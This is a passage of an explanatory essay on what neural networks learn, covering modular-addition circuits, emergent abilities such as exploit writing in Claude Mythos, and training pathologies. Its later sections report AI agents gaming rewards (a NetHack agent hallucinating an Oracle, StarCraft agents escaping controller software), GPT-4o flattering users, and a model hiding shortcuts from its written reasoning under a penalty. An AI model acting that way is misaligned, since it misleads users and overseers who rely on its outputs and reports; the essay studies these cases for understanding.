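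Which method a network learned depended on how it used attention. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a fixed version that treats all positions alike. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. The researchers think this is because attention can multiply, while the other layers can compute absolute values more easily than products, and the Pizza needs only absolute values.

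Many networks fitted neither description. Among the networks that got every held-out sum right, only 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have used untidy versions of the same methods.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), disputes the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. The researchers downloaded one of the original Clock networks and found the Pizza's halfway points inside it. After examining hundreds of newly trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Networks with fixed attention looked almost the same as those with ordinary attention. A network that received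 the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a doughnut-like surface instead. Flattening this surface in the right way produces the Pizza's disc, so the researchers count both shapes as one family.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what all these networks have in common. It compares their method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a small set, and only 10 is in both sets. The frequencies in a network approximately narrow down the answer in the same way. In the example of 100 + 20, frequency 14 narrows the answer to a group that includes both 7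 and 15, and frequency 35 excludes 15.

Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail one ignores, just as two programmers can both write bubble sort in different code. Researchers still disagree about the steps in one of the most closely studied networks, even though they have every weight and the task is simple enough for a child to learn.

### Is training a search for short programs?

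Some researchers, especially at AI companies and in *interpretability* (the study of what networks compute internally), generalize from such cases. They suggest that deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis, which finds simple programs made of reusable parts and so approximates Solomonoff's method.

Modular addition is their clearest example, since the network replaced thousands of memorized answers with one compact procedure. In another example, researchers led by Chris Olah showed in 2020 that a car detector in an image network combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. The network reuses the same simple detectors for many other tasks, much as programs share subroutines.

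To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of *d* inputs to within an error *ε*, a method needs a number of adjustable parameters that grows like (1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*), where *r* measures how smooth the function is. With an error of 0.01 and *r* = 2, this means about ten billion parameters for 10 inputs and 10²⁰ for 20. Photographs can have millions of inputs, yet networks of practical size recognize what is in them. The functions people care about must therefore have some special structure. Plausibly, it is that a short program with many small steps can compute them. Networks of moderate size can represent any function that a logic circuit of moderate size computes. This shows that a suitable network exists, but not how gradient descent finds it.

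Supporters of the hypothesis concede that gap and others. Networks as legible as the modular addition one are rare, though supporters argue that the rest may contain programs in a form that researchers can't read with current tools. It is also unclear what would count as a program in a network. Weights change smoothly, unlike source code, which changes in discrete steps, so one can gradually turn a network with some subroutine into one without it, with no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

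Some of the criticism is about the term "program synthesis", which to specialists means established techniques such as the one behind FlashFill. A specialist can fairly object that applying it to training adds little, since fitting a curve and finding a program are both ways of finding a function that matches data, and that the usual term for learning programs from examples is "program induction". Supporters answer that their claim is stronger. Fitting a polynomial searches only among polynomials, whereas a large network can represent almost any function that a computer can compute efficiently, yet training tends to find one that generalizes. They prefer "synthesis" because gradient descent seems to build a program gradually instead of testing candidates one by one.

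The two sides disagree less once they have cleared up the terms. A critic can accept that networks find fairly simple solutions made of parts and still expect those solutions to resemble an evolved organism or program, modular in many ways but full of odd dependencies. The two sides still disagree about how simple and how general the learned programs are, and experiments can address that.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

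Large language models don't seem to use a single tidy procedure even for ordinary arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. They found about 200 important units, roughly 1.5 percent of the total, in each of the later layers.

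Most of these units followed a partial rule. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when an input fell in a certain range or matched another numerical pattern. The model answers 226 − 68 by combining many such rules, each of which adds a little support for 158. In the smaller version of Llama 3, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important units for each operation to at least one kind of rule, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 60 percent. They call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table. It was already the main mechanism early in training.

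Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about three mid-sized models. They found numbers arranged along a helix, a curve that circles around while moving forward as the numbers grow, and proposed that the models add with the Clock method. They tested this by changing the models' internal values and observing the effects.

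These accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that reads one part of a helix would respond to a range of numbers or to a repeating pattern, and someone looking at that unit alone might well call it a partial rule. The modular addition network also gets its answer by combining frequencies, none of which is conclusive alone. But the difference matters for predicting behavior, because a general procedure for addition keeps working on longer numbers, while a collection of partial rules can fail wherever no rule applies.

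### Some short programs are hard to learn

If training favored short programs in the ordinary sense, two algorithms with nearly the same source code should be about equally easy to learn. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) tested such a pair, both of which explore a graph, though to study a different property. *Breadth-first search* visits all the neighbors of the starting node, then all their neighbors, and so on. *Depth-first search* follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up and tries the next. A programmer can turn one into the other by changing little more than the order in which the program takes nodes from its list.

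Saldyt and Kambhampati took networks designed for graphs and trained them on both algorithms and on the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. All three networks got about 99 percent right on graphs of the sizes in their training data. The table gives their average percentages on larger graphs.

| Training data | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman–Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a record of the algorithm's steps | 94.8 | 11.8 | 86.6 |
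| Without it | 98.7 | 16.5 | 90.1 |

Depth-first search normally produces longer and more complicated records than breadth-first search, which might have explained its failure. So the researchers also made the breadth-first records artificially long, and accuracy was still 92.9 percent. When they simplified the depth-first records, accuracy stayed low, at 11.7 percent.

Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms that many processors could run in parallel in a few rounds. Breadth-first search is one such algorithm, while depth-first search appears to need its steps one after another. They call the hypothesis preliminary, and three algorithms in one family of networks can't establish it. But the result counts against any simple link between the length of a program's source code and how easily a network learns it.

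The successful networks' internal steps resembled those of the textbook algorithms early in a run and then diverged. Errors on larger graphs suggest that the methods the networks had learned instead were not fully correct. The researchers also set a network's weights by hand so that it ran an algorithm correctly, then trained it further. Depending on the order of the data, this training could move the network away from the correct solution.

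### Simplicity measured in weights

For networks, a better measure of a program's simplicity might be the number of weight settings that produce it, instead of its lines of code. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many settings give the same function. For example, if a unit always outputs zero, the weights that carry its output to the next layer can take any value. A program that leaves much of the network idle therefore has more weight settings that produce it.

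The theory measures this room by how fast it shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly like *ε*^*λ*, where *λ* is the *learning coefficient*. Suppose there is a single weight *w* whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², *w* must lie within √*ε* of 0, so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, *λ* is 1/4. For *ε* = 0.0001, the allowed range is 0.02 wide in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A lower *λ* means a simpler solution in this sense.

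For a learner that considers all weight settings at once and weighs them by how well they explain *n* examples, Watanabe showed that the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

*n* · *L* + *λ* · ln *n*

where *L* is the average loss. Suppose a rough solution has a loss of 0.01 and *λ* = 50, and an exact one has a loss of 0 and *λ* = 100. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 355 and 691, so the rough solution wins. With 100,000 examples they are about 1,576 and 1,151, and the exact one wins. More data can therefore change which program the learner prefers, even if the new examples are just like the old ones.

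This fits the general pattern of trading accuracy against simplicity, but gradient descent learns differently. It follows a single path from its starting weights and may never come near the largest region of good settings. The modular addition network memorized the answers first and kept that solution for thousands of steps, which a formula for the final preference doesn't explain. Applying the theory to ordinary training also requires showing that gradient descent tends to reach the settings the formula predicts, which nobody has done in general.

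### How much can anyone predict?

Theory now predicts a good deal about how networks solve modular addition. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the circular arrangement from two properties of addition: neither the order of the numbers nor their grouping matters. The derivation assumes that the network has already learned these properties and the numbers lie on a continuous loop, so it explains the shape of the solution more than how training finds it.

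McCracken and colleagues predict how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks *m* of them at random for addition modulo *n*, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every other by more than *δm*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for a modulus of *n* = 113, with an even chance and a small margin of *δ* = 0.1, and ten are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow logarithmically with the modulus. But the theory treats the frequencies as random, so Nanda and colleagues could not have used it to predict frequencies 14 or 52.

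Developers' predictions get weaker as the question gets more specific. They can usually tell in advance that a network will do well on new examples like those in its training data, and sometimes which kinds of algorithm it will have trouble learning. They generally can't predict when a sudden improvement will come, or what the network will do on inputs where the fitting programs give different outputs. In the experiment with brackets, the random seed alone could determine whether a network followed the counting rule or the nesting rule, so knowing the architecture and data wasn't enough to predict which it would follow.

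All the successful predictions were also about tasks where people already knew the right answer to every input and could list some plausible algorithms. Nobody has such a list for predicting the next word of a text. Developers have to train a language model first and then examine it to find out which program it has learned, and they will find only the behaviors they think to test for.

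## Where do capabilities that nobody trained for come from?

Many different skills help a language model predict the next word during pretraining, because the text includes recipes, court rulings, chess games, source code and much else. This is true even though pretraining, like writing a sorting routine, seems to involve only one task.

### What predicting text rewards

To predict the next word after "The capital of Kenya is", the network needs a fact. To continue "17 + 25 =", it needs to add, or at least to approximate addition. It needs to translate when an English sentence is followed by the words "in French", and it may need to write corrected code after a description of a fault in a program. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the word that actually follows. If that probability rises from 10 to 50 percent, the loss for that word falls from 2.30 to 0.69, whatever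 skill was responsible. Gradient descent can therefore strengthen skills that nobody listed.

A model uses the same weights for every kind of text, so a component that helps with many kinds is reinforced by all of them. A well-studied example is *induction*, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If an article has mentioned Tibor Radó and the word "Tibor" comes up again, "Radó" is a good guess. In small transformers, two attention components combine to produce this guess. The first, in an early layer, records at each position which word came before it, so the position of "Radó" records "Tibor". When "Tibor" appears again, the second component finds the position with the matching record and raises the probability of the word there. This works for any pair of words, including names that never occurred in training, and it lowers the loss on novels, contracts and source code.

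Most tasks need several such sub-skills at once. A hundred sub-skills can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far more than any developer could test. Most of these combinations are useless, and a network that has the separate skills may still combine them badly. But training only needs to reward each sub-skill on the texts where it helps, and some combinations may then work on tasks that never appeared in the training data. This explanation is plausible for large models, though researchers have traced only a few such combinations inside them.

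A library of hand-written functions also allows an enormous number of combinations, but a programmer has to write the code that joins the functions. A prompt can be enough to get a language model to combine its skills.

### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

The best-known early case is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Its developers used *few-shot prompting*, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case. The model completes the text, and its weights don't change. For example, a prompt might list "sea: mer" and "bread: pain" and end with "cheese:". The most probable next word is "fromage", which is also the correct translation.

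The largest version of GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition right, about 80 percent of three-digit additions and fewer than 10 percent of five-digit ones. The next largest version, with 13 billion weights instead of 175 billion, solved two-digit problems only about half the time. Researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorized answers explain little of this performance.

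GPT-3's loss function did not specify translation or arithmetic as tasks, but its ability to do them was not completely surprising. A year earlier, GPT-2 had translated some French into English, and its developers wrote that the result surprised them. They had deliberately removed non-English web pages from the training data, though about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through. By the time they trained GPT-3, they expected larger models to learn more from their prompts, and they designed many of their tests to measure this.

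### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. Its most striking new ability was writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do something its developers meant to prevent. Writing an exploit is a separate skill from finding the flaw. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

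Carlini and colleagues tested whether both models could exploit flaws in part of Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 and got partway to an exploit in 29 more cases. In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, starting from roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

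Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos to have these capabilities, and credit general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This fits the idea that different tasks share sub-skills. Someone who writes an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it will do with unusual input, write and debug a program, and keep to a long plan when parts of it fail. These skills are also useful in ordinary programming, which Anthropic certainly trained for. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it also require much of the same understanding.

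However, this explanation depends on the developer's own account, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. The training text probably included a lot of public writing about security, and some coding exercises may have involved security flaws. Training a comparable model without that material would test the explanation directly, but it would be very expensive.

Some outside evidence supports this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish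 it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute increasingly sees such skills as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. Because two companies' models reached a similar level, a peculiarity of Anthropic's training is a less likely cause.

### How surprising was it?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos reached a score that the trend would have reached around November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

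Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of model use for the search, so people may have found more flaws simply because they looked harder. The developers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

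The AI Security Institute measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat both trends.

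AI companies were working hard to improve their models' programming, and the institute estimated that time horizons for software engineering in general were doubling about every 4.2 months. Someone who knew this could have predicted that exploit writing would improve too, but the size of the improvement was much harder to predict, even for people who measured such abilities professionally.

The institute underestimated progress again later in the year. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The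 institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and models solved it the first time it was used. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

The conditions favored the models, because OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The results are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. This ability is also a less clear example of one that nobody asked for. By then OpenAI was rating its models' hacking ability and offering a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 to approved security professionals, so the company at least knew to look for it.

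### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers disagree about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that they sometimes do. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ..." (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). In few-shot prompting, this means that models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then score well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

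Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly and predictably.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is right with probability *p*²⁰.

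| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

A researcher who counts correct steps sees steady improvement from 16 to 19 to 19.8, while one who counts only completely correct answers sees performance go from hardly ever succeeding to usually succeeding.

The simulated network attack with 32 steps shows the same effect in real data. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos completed 22, a substantial but unremarkable gain. However, Opus 4.6 never completed the whole attack, while Mythos did so in 3 out of 10 attempts. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because the steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and a model can recover from some mistakes.

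The improvement between the more recent models also looks less sudden on other tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the institute's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra always did. But in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The gains were large, but the older model already had some of the ability.

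A scoring method can also hide a jump in capability. Epoch AI notes that many of the first benchmarks used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The gap between them appeared only when newer, harder tests came out.

The jumps matter even if Schaeffer's argument is right. An exploit that is 90 percent finished is of little use to an attacker, so the rise from 2 working exploits to 181 made a practical difference however smoothly the underlying skills improved. But the argument does change how well people could have predicted the rise. If developers know the steps and measure them separately, they may get a warning they wouldn't get from the final score.

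Smoother scores don't remove every jump, though. When the modular addition network suddenly generalized, its loss on unseen sums fell sharply too. Chance can also make a gradual change look sudden. The random seed could determine whether the networks of Zhao and colleagues learned to add long numbers, so someone who trained only one network of each size might see a jump even though the probability of success was rising gradually.

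Havlík thinks the argument about scoring misses the main point. In his view, an ability such as recognizing cats belongs to a network as a whole and not to any single unit, and such abilities arise from the interaction of many simple parts, as in other complex physical systems. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the outcome of training as much as replacing all the starting weights. The individual weights are therefore practically unpredictable, but the network's overall performance can still be predictable. For example, the 50 image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different seeds were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

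*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) raises a different objection, that people should not confuse emergent capability with emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable because engineers gave it many efficient methods, and a language model might likewise have many separate capabilities without humanlike general understanding. This distinction affects conclusions about the model's mind, but an unexpected capability can surprise developers whether or not the model has such understanding.

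### Forecasting the loss and forecasting abilities

Developers can predict a model's loss surprisingly well before they train it. In a series of models trained in the same way, the loss *L* tends to follow a simple curve as the amount of computation *C* grows:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L*₀ is the part of the loss that more computation would not remove. If *b* is 0.05, using ten times as much computation reduces the rest of the loss by about 11 percent. Developers fit *L*₀, *a* and *b* to the losses of small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

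The loss is so regular partly because it is an average over an enormous number of words. Different skills improve at different times, and the average can look smooth even if some skills appear suddenly. But averaging also hides individual skills. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those words by 2. The average loss falls by only 0.00002, which is too little to notice. Two models with practically the same loss could therefore differ completely in this skill.

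Researchers have tried to use the loss to make more specific predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several attempts. Work from 2024 suggests that abilities depend more on a model's pretraining loss than on its number of weights, and often appear once the loss falls below some threshold. Another 2024 study, covering 31 language models and 12 benchmarks, found a correlation of about −0.95 between benchmark scores and a measure closely related to the loss. In 2025, researchers used the loss on one set of texts to predict the loss on another, for models trained with up to about 20 times as much computation. Developers can therefore predict the loss on texts closer to the skill they care about.

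These relationships hold best for broad abilities and for models made in similar ways. Even a correlation of −0.95 leaves about a tenth of the variation in scores unexplained, and a particular model can be far from the trend line, as Mythos was on Epoch AI's index.

A more precise method works during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each one learned induction. Since induction needs a component that records the preceding word, Howe used the appearance of this component as an early sign. It predicted the order in which the networks would learn induction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15 percent of the training run.

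The training loss gave an equally good ranking, but only about 50 steps ahead. Howe also predicted when each of 15 networks not used to set up the method would learn induction, to within a window of 300 steps, and all 15 learned it within their window. The predictions were on record before the results existed, which makes them more convincing than an explanation after the fact.

Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose earlier stages are already known. Similar signs may exist for exploit writing in a large model, but someone would first have to identify the internal components it depends on. All of these methods also only predict abilities that people already know to look for. Security benchmarks existed before Mythos, so people could at least draw a trend line for exploit writing, but there are no earlier scores to extrapolate for an ability nobody has thought of.

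### Abilities that people discover late

Sometimes a model seems to gain an ability although its weights have not changed. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an existing OpenAI model a set of arithmetic word problems, and it got 17.7 percent right. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, it got 78.7 percent right. The model could already solve most of these problems, but the usual prompt didn't bring the ability out. Similarly, bubble sort was decades old when Ackley measured its tolerance of faulty comparisons.

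Tools and computing budgets have a similar effect. When the AI Security Institute estimates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (words or word fragments) per task and uses simple supporting software. This keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do. Within this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

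A company may keep a model's name while it continues training, so it can be hard to tell whether a new capability comes from new weights or from new ways of using old ones. In April, the institute reported that Mythos could not complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment. A later version, which was a changed model under the same name, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and raised its score on the 32-step attack from 3 to 6 out of 10.

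The simplest way to distinguish the two cases is to give the old model the new prompt, tools or budget. If it succeeds, it already had the ability. Anthropic tested exploit writing by repeating the Firefox experiment it had already run on Opus 4.6, so most of the difference probably came from the new model. A fair comparison of how well models find flaws would give older models the same budget as Mythos. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented, though recognizing a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

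A failed test is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the network that both Astra models broke into, but the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

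## Why do trained models pick up exploits and habits nobody wanted?

Besides unrequested skills, training can produce unwanted behavior, mainly in two ways. Sometimes the stated objective differs from what the developers want, and the model learns behavior that satisfies only the objective. In other cases, a behavior rewarded in one setting spreads to settings where nobody meant to encourage it.

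The OpenBSD defect was an ordinary software bug, so once it was found, a programmer could identify the missing check and see what to add. Developers who notice an odd habit in a trained model have no comparable line of code to fix.

### How training finds a loophole

GenProg's empty list was a case of specification gaming, which people who train networks usually call *reward hacking*. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to it because it makes whatever led to a reward more likely. Suppose a network early in training completes a task as intended once in 10,000 attempts and through a loophole once in 100. The loophole then accounts for about a hundred times as many rewarded attempts as the intended method, and each update makes it more common.

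*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior, 16 of them new, from researchers who saw it firsthand. It is a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection on digital evolution, but most of its stories are about neural networks.

In one of them, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent (a network that chooses a character's moves) to play NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character found somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Getting there normally takes skill in fighting, planning a route and managing supplies, so the researchers considered it a good test of general NetHack ability. Because an untrained agent almost never gets that far, they added a second reward based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress.

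The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its games, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. But when the researchers looked at the games, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this makes the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen changes appearance at random each turn. The code that checked for success only looked for an Oracle symbol next to the character, and a nearby monster often turned into one eventually. If there were 400 possible appearances, for example, a single neighboring monster would have a 63 percent chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 400 turns.

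Jakob Foerster describes another case, from small battles in the war game StarCraft II. A separate agent controlled each unit, and the researchers expected the agents to learn to coordinate their attacks. The reward rose during training, so the plan seemed to be working. But the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in player, a conventional program good enough to win the battles.

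In both cases, the fault was an ordinary bug in hand-written code. The success check ignored hallucinations, and the training software had a gap at its boundary. The StarCraft researchers could close that gap by editing the code, but this doesn't change a network that has already learned to exploit it, so the network needs more training. These bugs were also harder to notice than most. Bugs often make a program crash or fail a test, but these raised the score, and the researchers discovered them only by watching the agents.

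Whether a flawed reward leads to an exploit can depend partly on where training starts. Researchers at OpenAI trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent found that it could click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment to get the item without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent still earned reward for it. When the researchers used the same reward but started from a network that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, the agent did not get stuck on this trick. They suspect that this network was already good at making basic tools, and real tools led to larger rewards later.

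These stories don't show how often training goes wrong, because Dharna and colleagues selected them for being surprising and nobody counted the training runs that went as planned. The 40 percent in the NetHack story is only how often one agent fooled one check. The collection therefore can't support its claim that unexpected behavior is "commonplace in modern AI". It does show that the problem occurs with more than one training method. For example, reinforcement learning produced a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground, and an evolutionary method had earlier produced a way for a six-legged robot to move upside down.

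### When people supply the score

Replacing the scoring code with human judgment doesn't remove the problem. In another account, researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects by asking people to compare video clips of its attempts. The trained claw moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

In April 2025 a similar weakness affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

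OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful signal can teach a model to flatter users if it has too much weight in training. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w*, the totals are 0.7 + 0.4*w* for the candid answer and 0.5 + 0.8*w* for the flattering one. The candid answer wins when *w* is below 0.5. Above that, training favors flattery, even though both signals still measure the same things.

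OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the numerical results. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

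OpenAI removed the update quickly. It finished rolling it out on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Programmers do much the same when they go back to an earlier version of their code.

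Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have contributed together. In ordinary software, a programmer could undo the changes one at a time and rerun the failing test. Doing this with a model can require another training run for each change, and in this case somebody first had to write the test.

Penalties can also have unintended effects. In a small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, but signs of actual shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable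 run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

### The goblins

In the second mechanism, a rewarded behavior spreads. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that did little harm, in which the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

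OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

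The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses, whereas an internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities.

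The playful instructions explained part of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training and used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward signal stood out. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality, but it gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the audited data sets. Up to this point, the goblins were another case of a reward that differed from what its developers intended.

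But the words also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy, although the reward applied only to Nerdy conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions started much lower.

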